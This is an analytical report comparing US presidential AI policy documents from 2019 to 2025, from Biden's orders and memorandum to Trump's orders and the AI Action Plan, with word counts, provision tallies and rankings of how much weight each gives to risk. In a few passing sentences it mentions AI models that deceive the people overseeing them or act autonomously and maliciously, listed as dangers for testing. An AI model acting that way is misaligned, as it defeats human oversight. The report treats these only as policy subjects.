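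Sullivan continued to pursue both aims after the speech. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, when a reporter asked him in January 2025 to name the greatest threat facing the incoming administration, he named the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia. He said "we have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules". In an interview later that year, which 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach* summarizes, he advocated "managed competition", in which the United States and China "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict.

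### The infrastructure order of January 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025 to get large AI data centers built on federal land. In its opening section, he wrote that competitors "are racing to take the lead in AI development and adoption". Biden therefore openly described AI as a race nine days before Trump made dominance the official policy. Vice President Kamala Harris also stressed rivalry in her *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025), saying the order would provide the infrastructure needed to "maintain America's competitive advantage".

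The order gave the Defense and Energy Departments until 28 February to each find at least three suitable sites, if possible, and until 30 June to announce winning bids from companies. The target was to start construction by the beginning of 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Biden attached many conditions, most of them unrelated to the dangers of AI. Companies would have to pay the full cost and obtain enough new clean power to match a data center's electricity use hour by hour. They would also have to buy an appropriate share of their advanced chips from American factories as far as practicable, or make a plan to qualify such chips for use. Officials were to favor sites where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average. Biden wanted to win the AI race, but he was willing to accept delays or higher costs to protect the climate, electricity customers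 and local residents.

Two of the conditions concern AI risk. Companies would have to follow security standards that protected model weights, among other things. They would also have to sign an agreement with AISI to cooperate on research and evaluations of the models they developed or ran at the site, so that the government could assess serious risks. Three months earlier, Biden had made such testing voluntary for everyone. He now required cooperation from companies that used federal land, although he let the two departments omit conditions they judged contrary to national security or the public interest.

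A company could still avoid the agreement by building on private land, so the requirement was more a bargain than a regulation. Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the departments were due to choose the winners and five months before construction was due to begin.

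## The 2025 orders and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, in a document that gives no reason connected with AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148, lists 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th, between one that ended vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump complained about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism". Those complaints might apply to the civil rights part of the AI order, but hardly to its requirement for test results on biological weapons.

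The White House gave specific reasons three days later in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It called Biden's order "dangerous" because it hindered innovation and imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". The White House did not name a requirement that had held a company back or argue that Biden had exaggerated the risk from weapons. The revocation is good evidence that officials disliked how Biden had responded to the danger, but weak evidence of what they thought of the danger itself.

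Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, and his order of 23 January refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The fact sheet also wrongly describes the 23 January order as revoking Biden's, and Trump repeated this error in December 2025.

Revoking Biden's AI order did not cancel everything agencies had done under it. Trump told two White House officials to review those actions, and gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. That deadline passed on 6 March 2025, but the AI memorandum remained in effect until June 2026. In a letter to Congress that March, the White House said that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, was still in effect. Biden's AI order had amended the underlying emergency order.

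### Dominance becomes the policy

President Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made global AI dominance US policy "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump did not define dominance or give a test for achieving it. He used the word once and "leadership" three times, counting the title.

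The only hazard Trump associated with AI systems in the order was that they might contain "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, accidents, privacy or discrimination, nor does it mention China, any other rival or an AI race. The fact sheet presents the order as building on those of 2019 and 2020. It says the 2020 order was meant to foster public trust, but Trump left public trust out of the new one.

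Officials reviewing Biden-era actions had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed from an obstructive action until they could cancel it. The director of the Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Russell Vought, the director, issued the replacements in early April, about ten days late. Trump also asked his advisers for an action plan "to achieve the policy set forth in section 2", which was American dominance in AI.

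Trump did not ask his advisers for a plan that balanced dominance against risk. They could have satisfied his order with a plan that ignored catastrophic misuse, so the risk provisions they included are more informative about their priorities than they would be in a document commissioned to cover safety.

### The plan's introduction

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, opens with an introduction signed by Michael Kratsios, the science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The introduction uses the word "race" six times in two pages, once for the space race. The metaphor appears only twice in the 21 pages that follow, in a complaint that adversaries have "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data and in a line about the power grid.

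The AI Action Plan gives a short argument for treating AI as a race, which is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It does not explain why a country in second place could not also benefit, or how anyone would know that the race was over. This makes the space race an awkward comparison, because landing people on the Moon was an obvious finish.

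The AI Action Plan is unclear about who is ahead. Its first sentence puts the United States in a race "to achieve" global dominance, but a few lines later it says Trump's January order called on America to "retain" dominance in that race. The January order called for sustaining and enhancing dominance, and did not mention a race.

The introduction sets out three principles for the whole plan. The first is that American workers should benefit from AI, and the second is that AI should be free of ideological bias. The third is a promise to prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which the plan says will take "constant vigilance".

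In that sentence, the officials undertook to *prevent* misuse and theft, but only to *monitor* for other risks. Monitoring is a reasonable response to a danger nobody has identified yet, but a weak one to dangers Biden had already named, such as a model that deceives the people overseeing it. A coder should record misuse here and leave the "unforeseen risks" unclassified, because the surrounding text doesn't show whether they include loss of control.

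### The three pillars

Pillar I, on innovation, takes up 11 of the plan's 23 numbered pages. Its main theme is that the government should remove rules and get more people to use AI. The plan describes slow adoption as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of good models, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It lists distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for reducing its risks among the causes of slow adoption. Trump's first-term officials had made much the same argument about public trust, but the plan gives it only half a sentence.

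The pillar covers many other subjects, including retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, automated laboratories, and priority access to computing power for the military in a national emergency. Two of its sections are notable for the dangers they omit:

- The section on open models, whose weights anyone can download, praises their value to startups, researchers and American influence. It leaves decisions about release to the developer and does not mention misuse, or Biden's warning that users may remove the safeguards.
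- The section on scientific data suggests sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models. It asks for protection of privacy and confidentiality, but not for a check on whether the data could help someone design a pathogen.

Pillar II of the AI Action Plan covered electricity, chips and data centers. The plan recommended exempting many data centers from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to them, and keeping existing power plants from closing early. It promised to reject "radical climate dogma", and so dropped the clean power conditions that Biden had attached to his infrastructure order. It kept security conditions, recommending that the infrastructure behind American AI be free of technology from foreign adversaries and that data centers for military and intelligence work be able to resist attacks by the most capable foreign governments.

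Pillar III of the AI Action Plan combines selling American AI to friendly countries with keeping it from hostile ones. The plan calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. This goal shows most clearly what officials meant by dominance, which was that allies would build on American technology and so would not come to depend on a rival's. The plan also calls for using location features on advanced chips to check that none had reached countries of concern, controlling the sale of more parts for chipmaking machines, and considering tariffs against allies who sold adversaries what American companies could not.

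The pillars contain no overall budget and few deadlines. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the policies within six to twelve months.

### The risk provisions

The AI Action Plan addresses catastrophic risk most directly on page 22. It says the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, lead evaluations of frontier models for these risks, in partnership with the developers and with help from agencies with expertise in weapons and hacking.

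The AI Action Plan justified testing American models partly on grounds of rivalry. Because American companies were ahead, a danger found in an American model was probably "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. This is a good argument for testing even if one cares only about foreign threats. This section of the plan therefore needs codes for both misuse and competition.

CAISI's other job in that section is to examine adversaries' AI systems used in the United States for security flaws, foreign influence and hidden backdoors. The plan assigns the center work in 11 of its 30 sections, including writing security standards for data centers and sharing intelligence on foreign AI projects. It does not propose a funding amount for this work, but it asks agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

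The evaluations depend on companies' cooperation. Officials did not set a threshold above which a developer would have to submit a model, a minimum number of models to test, or a deadline for starting. They also did not say what should happen if a model failed.

The AI Action Plan's firmest recommendation is to require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so a supplier's or laboratory's own assurance would no longer be enough. It also recommends a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would help them spot a buyer who tries another company after a refusal or splits an order among several so that no single part looks alarming.

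The requirement would leave out anyone without federal research funding, including a private company or a lone terrorist, unless their suppliers chose to screen all customers. Still, it is one of the plan's few proposals for a new obligation to reduce a risk.

The AI Action Plan's section on research covers interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its answers), control, and robustness against inputs designed to fool it. The plan acknowledges that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It recommends a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It also recommends prioritizing these subjects in the next national research plan.

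The AI Action Plan calls for much of the same research that people worried about loss of control want, but mainly so that the military and other high-stakes users can rely on AI. It never suggests that a model might resist correction. The coding rules therefore classify the stated danger as reliability, with a note that the research could also reduce loss of control. The plan has no passage as direct as the one in Biden's 2023 order about models that evade human oversight through deception.

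The AI Action Plan calls for the government to prepare for AI failures that could disrupt critical services or infrastructure. It recommends that CAISI and the rest of NIST work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of emergency response teams. The government's guides for handling cyberattacks would also have to cover AI, and security chiefs would have to consult their agencies' AI officers. A separate center under the Department of Homeland Security would send warnings about AI threats to power companies, hospitals and similar organizations. The plan encourages information sharing but would not require AI companies to report accidents.

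The recommendation to build and maintain national security evaluations appears word for word under both frontier models and biosecurity. A coder tallying these provisions should count it once, or at least say so if counting it twice.

### What officials removed or opposed

The Action Plan recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. This mistake suggests that officials were more interested in rejecting a set of ideas than in editing the text. They did not propose withdrawing the framework.

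The AI Action Plan gives very little attention to harms to rights. It mentions civil liberties once, in the section on scientific datasets, and does not mention discrimination by race or sex. It does discuss sexually explicit deepfakes, which Trump had already addressed by signing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and fake evidence in court, for which it recommends new guidance and a test for detection tools.

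State laws were a larger target. The AI Action Plan said that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether federal or state. Besides the recommendation to withhold some federal AI money, it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's legal duties. The plan did not name a state law that was too strict or describe one that was prudent enough to keep.

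The AI Action Plan also objects to the AI proposals of international bodies, including the United Nations, the G7 and the G20. It criticizes burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct" that it says promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. It still supports "like-minded nations" working together, and it tells diplomats to argue for approaches that encourage innovation. But the section on frontier models proposes no joint work on danger, and the biosecurity section does so only in a sentence about persuading allies to adopt DNA screening.

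### Where the plan names China

The body of the plan names China in four places on three pages:

| Page | Passage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | CAISI should study models from the People's Republic of China for censorship and Communist Party talking points | To show political bias in Chinese models |
| 14 | China has "rapidly built out their grid" while American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s | To argue for more power plants and power lines |
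| 20 | The section heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" | To set a diplomatic goal |
| 20 | Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance | To explain why American diplomats should oppose some international proposals |

These passages contain no warning that China might use AI to attack the United States, or that Chinese models might overtake American ones. The introduction, where most of the race language appears, refers only to "competitors". The sections on chip exports use terms such as "foreign adversaries" and "countries of concern", although China is plainly the main country meant.

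News summaries often named China as the opponent where officials had not. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the policy as focused on American supremacy "in the race with China". That is a fair interpretation, but quoting it as the plan's own wording would overstate how openly officials identified the opponent.

### The argument over safety

The case that Trump abandoned safety is strongest on company obligations. He removed the requirement that companies report large training runs and test results, and neither his January order nor the plan replaced it. A developer that found its new model gave good advice on making a pathogen could therefore tell nobody in government and still comply with both documents. Officials also wanted to discourage states from passing strict rules of their own, which made it less likely that states would require such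 reports instead.

Critics can also point to officials' statements at the plan's launch. Trump declared it policy to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to TIME. In the White House's official announcement (2025), Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". Taken literally, both statements rule out any safety test that would make the country lose its lead. But they are launch slogans, and Sacks used the same announcement to warn against "Orwellian uses of AI".

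Several groups that work on AI risk nevertheless found much to like in the plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised its attention to interpretability and control, its work on evaluations, and CAISI's role in setting standards. It judged that all three recommended research actions would likely help secure frontier models. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the proposals on incident response, and his colleague Bill Anderson-Samways considered the emphasis on secure and reliable military AI a particular strength.

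Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, went further and compared the plan's evaluation program to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug approval. The comparison is too generous, because a company can't legally sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, whereas the plan asks regulators only to "explore" using AI evaluations when they apply existing law.

The favorable readers are right that officials took some catastrophic risks seriously. A plan for dominance did not need to include DNA screening with enforcement, and including it had no obvious political benefit. But the critics are right about the means, since nearly every other safety recommendation is for the government to study, test or advise, and relies on AI companies to cooperate. The critics' case is stronger still on discrimination and similar harms, because the plan no longer discusses them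 and drops the obligations to address them.

### The July orders

Trump signed three executive orders on the day he released the plan. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) applies mainly to projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. It offers them loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and access to federal land. The power sources it lists include gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

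That order also revoked Biden's infrastructure order of January 2025, in a single sentence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that Biden would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also ended the requirement that companies on federal land protect model weights and cooperate with government evaluations of their models. Trump's order included no equivalent, although cooperation on testing had nothing to do with diversity or the climate.

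The second order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Trump complained that one AI model had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. He wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". In discussions of AI risk, "existential" usually refers to human extinction, so a keyword search for the term would misclassify this sentence as a warning about extinction.

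The order's requirements are milder than its rhetoric. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions or other documents that shape a model's political judgments, and Trump told OMB to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. He also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order still has more force than most of the plan's safety provisions, because a vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

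The third order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set up a program for exporting complete packages of American AI. In it, Trump made it policy to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI "developed by our adversaries", whom he did not name. Proposals had to include measures to secure the models and comply with export controls, but did not have to show that anyone had tested the models for dangerous abilities.

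### The Genesis Mission and the National Security Strategy

In November Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a platform on which AI systems could use federal scientific data to form hypotheses, run experiments and speed up research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems, in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and advanced manufacturing, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

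In the order, Trump discussed risk only as a security matter. He required strict vetting of users, protection of classified and private data, and defenses against hackers. These rules could keep a spy or a terrorist off the platform, but the order contains nothing about mistakes an AI agent might make while running laboratory experiments, or about dangerous results an authorized user might obtain. The omission is surprising because Trump compared the project to the Manhattan Project.

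The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is dated November, but the administration released it overnight into 5 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's National Security Strategy Veers Inward in Telling Shift* (2025). It covers all of foreign and security policy. In its main statement on AI, the administration says it wants American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", to "drive the world forward" (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2025). MeriTalk noted that the strategy lists this among the country's "core, vital interests".

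That sentence counts as leadership under the coding rules, because a country can set the direction for others without an unchallenged lead. It places AI high among national goals, but it is not enough on its own to rank AI's dangers against its advantages.

### The December order on state laws

Six days later, on 11 December, Trump turned the plan's cautious recommendations on state AI laws into commands. Congress had already dropped a proposal to suspend such laws after opposition, as CSET recalled in July. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, contains the clearest statement in the 2025 orders that winning the race requires fewer rules. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

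Trump objected to state AI laws on three grounds. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, and that some laws reach beyond the state's own borders. He also claimed that some states require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and gave Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example. The first objection supports a single national standard, whether strict or lenient, but Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" one.

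The main instructions were these:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it would lose access to certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws.
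- The FCC had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two of Trump's advisers had to draft a proposal for Congress to do the same by statute.

The proposal to Congress could not call for overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The exceptions did not stop the task force from challenging such rules in court if it thought them inconsistent with the policy. Laws against catastrophic risk were not among the exceptions, although Trump allowed officials to add "other topics".

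Suppose a state required developers of frontier models to report evidence that a model could help make biological weapons. Commerce might decide that the law was not onerous, and the FCC might adopt a similar requirement nationwide. But the order does not require either agency to consider how much danger the state law prevents. The test is whether the law conflicts with a minimally burdensome policy for global dominance. The order is therefore better evidence for critics of the July plan than the plan itself was.

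## Scoring the documents side by side

The six texts are Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's 2024 memorandum, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), and the Action Plan of July 2025. The longest is about thirty times as long as the shortest, so raw totals would mostly measure length.

### Counting rules

The word counts cover headings and body text, including the legal paragraphs that close each order. They leave out titles, contents pages, footnotes, lists of addressees, signatures and the quotation from Trump at the front of the Action Plan. They also leave out the names of documents, laws and government offices. Otherwise a mention of the National Energy Dominance Council would count as a statement about AI dominance, and the full name of the AI Safety Institute would count as a statement about safety.

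"Competitor or adversary" counts only foreign rivals, so it includes the "adversarial nations" of the 2019 order but not "adversarial robustness" in the Action Plan, which is a technical term.

The lengths of the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum are estimates from their character counts, so the memorandum's rates could be off by two or three percent. The 2023 order has no term rates because its full text still needs a checked count. Page counts would be a poor measure of length, since CSIS puts the memorandum at nearly 40 pages and the official compilation prints it in 21.

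Editions can also differ in wording. The White House web page for the Action Plan has "a new era of human flourishing" where the published plan has "a new golden age". The counts use the published plan.

A provision counts under catastrophic misuse if its text or heading mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, or the use of AI in cyberattacks. Each numbered paragraph or bullet with its own task counts once. Sub-points that list a task's contents, define its terms or require a report on it do not count separately. The count for the 2023 order covers section 4, on safety and security.

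### The scores

The first figure in each term cell is the rate per 1,000 words, and the figure in brackets is the number of uses.

| Measure | 2019 order | 2020 order | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum | January 2025 order | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 2,700 | 2,500 | about 20,000 | about 10,400 | 630 | 8,300 |
| China or Chinese | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.6 (5) |
| Competitor or adversary | 3.0 (8) | 0 | – | 0.8 (8) | 0 | 2.0 (17) |
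| Dominance | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1.6 (1) | 0.6 (5) |
| Leadership | 1.9 (5) | 0 | – | 0.7 (7) | 3.2 (2) | 0.6 (5) |
| Risk | 0 | 0.8 (2) | – | 6.3 (66) | 0 | 1.8 (15) |
| Safety | 1.1 (3) | 1.2 (3) | – | 3.8 (40) | 0 | 0.1 (1) |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-named goal | Leadership | Use of AI in government, in ways that foster trust | Safety and security | Leadership in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Dominance | Dominance |
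| Provisions on catastrophic misuse | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| What yields in a conflict | No general rule, though openness yields to protection from rivals | Agency use yields to risk | Unclear: caution must not "unduly" reduce benefits | Agency use yields to bans and precautions, but officials can waive precautions for critical missions | Biden-era safeguards yield to dominance | Regulation yields if it "unduly" restricts innovation |

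The first-named goal comes from the sentence or section that states the policy. The Action Plan has no such section, so its entry comes from the first sentence of the introduction.

Of the 12 provisions in the 2023 order, four concern screening DNA orders and three concern testing models or reporting on them. Two require studies of weapons risks, two deal with federal data that could help someone build a weapon, and one covers foreign customers of American cloud companies. In the 2024 memorandum, seven of the 13 provisions concern chemical and biological dangers. Three are for the AI Safety Institute, two are for the Energy Department and concern nuclear risks, and one is for the National Security Agency and concerns cyberattacks.

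The Action Plan calls for testing frontier models with their developers, keeping national security evaluations up to date, requiring DNA screening, and helping DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

### What the word counts miss

The word "catastrophic" appears in none of the five texts with full counts, although the 2024 memorandum has 13 provisions on weapons and cyberattacks. A researcher who searched only for that word could wrongly conclude that officials had ignored such risks.

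The counts for rivalry are misleading in another way. The 2019 order has the highest rate for competitors and adversaries, 1.5 times the Action Plan's, but it contains no language about an AI race. The January 2025 order made dominance the policy, yet it has the highest rate for "leadership" because it uses the word twice in a very short text.

Some uses of "risk" also refer to things other than hazards from AI itself. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden used it for the climate, the vetting of immigrants and the danger of "losing ground to strategic competitors", but about 58 of the 66 uses there concern hazards from AI. In the White House's Action Plan, about 10 of the 15 do. The other five concern security threats to American AI companies (two uses), attacks that make AI systems perform badly, the diversion of chips, and foreign adversaries in general. Counting only the uses about hazards from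 AI gives rates of about 5.6 per 1,000 words for the memorandum and 1.2 for the plan, a wider gap than in the table.

The Action Plan's uses are also concentrated, with six of the 15 in the section on frontier models, which takes up less than a page. Its only use of "safety" is in "safety-critical".

Outside coding by AGORA shows the same pattern, with nine risk factors tagged for the 2024 memorandum and none for the Action Plan. But the Action Plan discusses AI-assisted biological and nuclear weapons, so it should have at least one risk tag. A second editor had yet to check the tags on either document.

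### A worked example: what to test frontier models for

Biden and Trump both wanted the government to test frontier models. Their lists of what to test for are a better basis for comparing the documents than their general vocabulary.

The table below compares section 3.3 of the White House's 2024 memorandum with the Action Plan's section on frontier models.

| Subject of testing | 2024 memorandum | Action Plan |
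|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological dangers | Yes, led by the Energy Department | Yes |
| Help with explosives | Not listed | Yes |
| Malicious behavior that a model carries out autonomously | Yes | Not listed |
| Automated building of other models with dangerous abilities | Yes | Not listed |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Yes, as appropriate | Not listed |
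| Backdoors and foreign influence | Not listed | Yes, in adversaries' systems |
| General ability | Benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | Comparison of American and adversary systems |

Both the memorandum and the Action Plan list cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon, but only the memorandum lists things a model might do without a person directing each step. These include autonomous malicious behavior, such as a model breaking into a computer network and choosing its own targets, and the automated building of further dangerous models. The memorandum separately lists "system autonomy" among the subjects of the AI Safety Institute's long-term testing program.

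A keyword search would not show this difference, because the phrase "malicious behavior" appears in both documents. In the Action Plan, the phrase refers to the AI systems of foreign adversaries and follows the word "backdoors", which are hidden ways into a system. The concern is that a rival has planted something in software that Americans use. Such behavior could be autonomous once triggered, but the plan treats it as a foreign threat rather than as something an American model might do.

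Length doesn't fully explain the omission. The Action Plan's section on frontier models has only about 270 words, while section 3.3 of the memorandum runs to roughly five pages, but the shorter section still includes explosives, backdoors and "the state of international AI competition".

The Action Plan also lists its dangers after the words "in areas such as", so the testers can add others. The memorandum similarly allows for "other risks". But Biden told the testers to look for autonomous behavior, while Trump's officials let them decide whether to do so. A coder should record the memorandum's two checks and its mention of autonomy as close to loss of control, and record nothing equivalent for the plan.

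### One action under two headings

The Action Plan's recommendation to maintain national security evaluations appears under both frontier models and biosecurity. Counting it twice would give five provisions on catastrophic misuse instead of four.

Two of the four distinct provisions concern evaluations and two concern DNA, so counting the duplicate would also make the plan seem to favor evaluations by three to two. Including those on recruitment and foreign systems, the two sections contain seven bullets but six separate recommendations.

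Removing duplicates from only one document would be unfair. No two of the memorandum's 13 provisions are identical, but some overlap. The Energy Department, for example, must build the capacity to test for nuclear risks and then use it to complete its first evaluations. The AI Safety Institute must set up a testing program and test at least two models. Merging both pairs would reduce the memorandum's count to 11, still almost three times the Action Plan's.

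### How much the ranking depends on the measure

The table below ranks the documents by how much weight they give to risk. The share of text is the number of uses of "risk" and "safety" divided by the uses of all the terms in the score table. It covers only the opening statements of purpose and policy, so that the 2023 order can be included. The share is 17 of 20 in the 2023 order, 11 of 16 in the 2024 memorandum, 1 of 5 in the Action Plan, 1 of 1 in the 2020 order, and zero in the 2019 and January 2025 orders.

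| Measure | Most weight on risk to least |
|---|---|
| Share of text | 2020, 2023, 2024, Action Plan, then 2019 and January 2025 tied |
| Placement | 2023, 2024, 2020, 2019, then January 2025 and Action Plan tied |
| Provisions on catastrophic misuse | 2024, 2023, Action Plan, then 2019, 2020 and January 2025 tied |
| What yields in a conflict | 2020, 2024, then 2019 and 2023 tied, Action Plan, January 2025 |

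Both Biden documents rank above both 2025 documents on every measure. That is the most reliable result, and it doesn't depend on exact counts.

The ranking of the two Biden documents is less certain. The memorandum has 13 provisions on catastrophic misuse and the 2023 order has 12, but all 12 of the order's have deadlines and only 10 of the memorandum's do. Counting only provisions with deadlines would put the order ahead of the memorandum. It would also drop Trump's Action Plan to zero, because none of its four provisions has a deadline. Adjusted for length, the memorandum leads with about 1.3 provisions per 1,000 words. The 2023 order is so long that it has only about 0.6, barely more than the Action Plan's 0.5.

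Trump's 2020 order changes rank the most, from first on two measures to joint last on another. Its first place for share of text depends on a single word, which appears in the phrase "improve safety" in a list of AI's potential benefits. Its first place on conflicts is better supported, since agencies had to fix or retire systems that broke the rules. But the order covered only agencies' own use of AI outside defense, so it can't show how Trump would have weighed risk against a lead over China.

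Nor do the measures agree on whether Trump gave less weight to risk in the Action Plan than in 2019. The plan ranks higher on share of text and on provisions, while the 2019 order ranks higher on placement and on conflicts. Averaging each document's places, with tied documents sharing the places between them, gives these results:

| Document | Average place among six | Average place without the January 2025 order |
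|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2023 order | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2020 order | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Action Plan | 4.4 | 4.25 |
| 2019 order | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| January 2025 order | 5.5 | – |

The Action Plan's lead over the 2019 order is too small to mean anything. Leaving either the share of text or the count of provisions out of the score puts the 2019 order ahead, and leaving the January 2025 order out of the comparison puts the two in a tie for last place.

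The short January order has a large effect on any summary of 2025. With it included, a 2025 document gives the least weight to risk on every measure, sometimes in a tie. Without it, the Action Plan is last only on placement and conflicts. Because the order is so short, its term rates are also sensitive to small changes in wording. One more use of "dominance" would double the order's rate, while one more in the Action Plan would raise its rate from 0.6 to 0.7.

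Averaging the two documents' rates gives 1.1 uses of "dominance" and 0.9 of "risk" per 1,000 words. Combining the texts before calculating the rates gives 0.7 and 1.7. The first method gives the 630-word document the same weight as the 8,300-word one, which makes "dominance" look more prominent than "risk" even though the combined text uses "risk" more than twice as often.

Pooling the texts gives better word rates, but the January order then barely affects them, even though it has a legal force that the Action Plan lacks. The report should therefore include the order when comparing conflict clauses but not when comparing word rates.

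## What changed when the presidency changed hands

The two largest shifts in the number of provisions on catastrophic misuse both came at a change of president, with a rise under Biden and a fall when Trump returned. The timing alone doesn't prove that American policy on AI risk depends on who is president, because much else changed at about the same times.

### Turnover and updating

A *turnover effect* is a change in the documents caused by people with different priorities taking office. An *updating effect* is a change caused by the same officials revising their views, for example after a model did something they had thought impossible.

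Nobody can observe either effect directly. A researcher can, however, put the documents in order of date and divide the total change into steps:

total change = steps at handovers + steps within presidencies

Here is the calculation for provisions on catastrophic misuse:

| From | To | Kind of step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 2020 order | Within Trump's first term | 0 |
| 2020 order | 2023 order | Handover to Biden | +12 |
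| 2023 order | 2024 memorandum | Within Biden's term | +1 |
| 2024 memorandum | January 2025 order | Handover to Trump | −13 |
| January 2025 order | Action Plan | Within Trump's second term | +4 |
| | | Total | +4 |

The handovers add up to −1 and the other steps to +5. The handover total is small only because a large rise and a large fall nearly canceled out, so each step needs reporting separately.

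The result also depends on which documents are included. Without the January 2025 order, the fall at the handover to Trump is 9 instead of 13, and the rise within his second term disappears. The smaller figure is probably fairer. Trump commissioned the Action Plan in the January order, so the six months between them were largely drafting time and don't show that anyone changed their mind.

These steps show when changes happened, but not why. A step at a handover combines the effect of changing presidents with the effects of everything else that happened between the two documents. Changes within a presidency can reflect new staff as well as new opinions, and the changes under each president need separate evidence.

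### Why two handovers cannot prove a cause

Nearly three years separate Trump's 2020 order from Biden's 2023 order, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Had Trump stayed in office, his administration might also have started to worry about AI and weapons by 2023. Only three months separate the Biden and Trump documents of October 2024 and January 2025, so officials had much less time to change their minds in response to new technology. The 2025 handover is therefore better evidence of how a change of president affected policy.

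The office behind the document changed too. Dean Ball, the Action Plan's organizing author, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the White House science office "held the pen", whereas under Biden the National Security Council had led most of the policy work that mattered. Institutions write about AI differently, so some of the difference between Biden's national security memorandum and the Action Plan may come from the change of office rather than the change of president.

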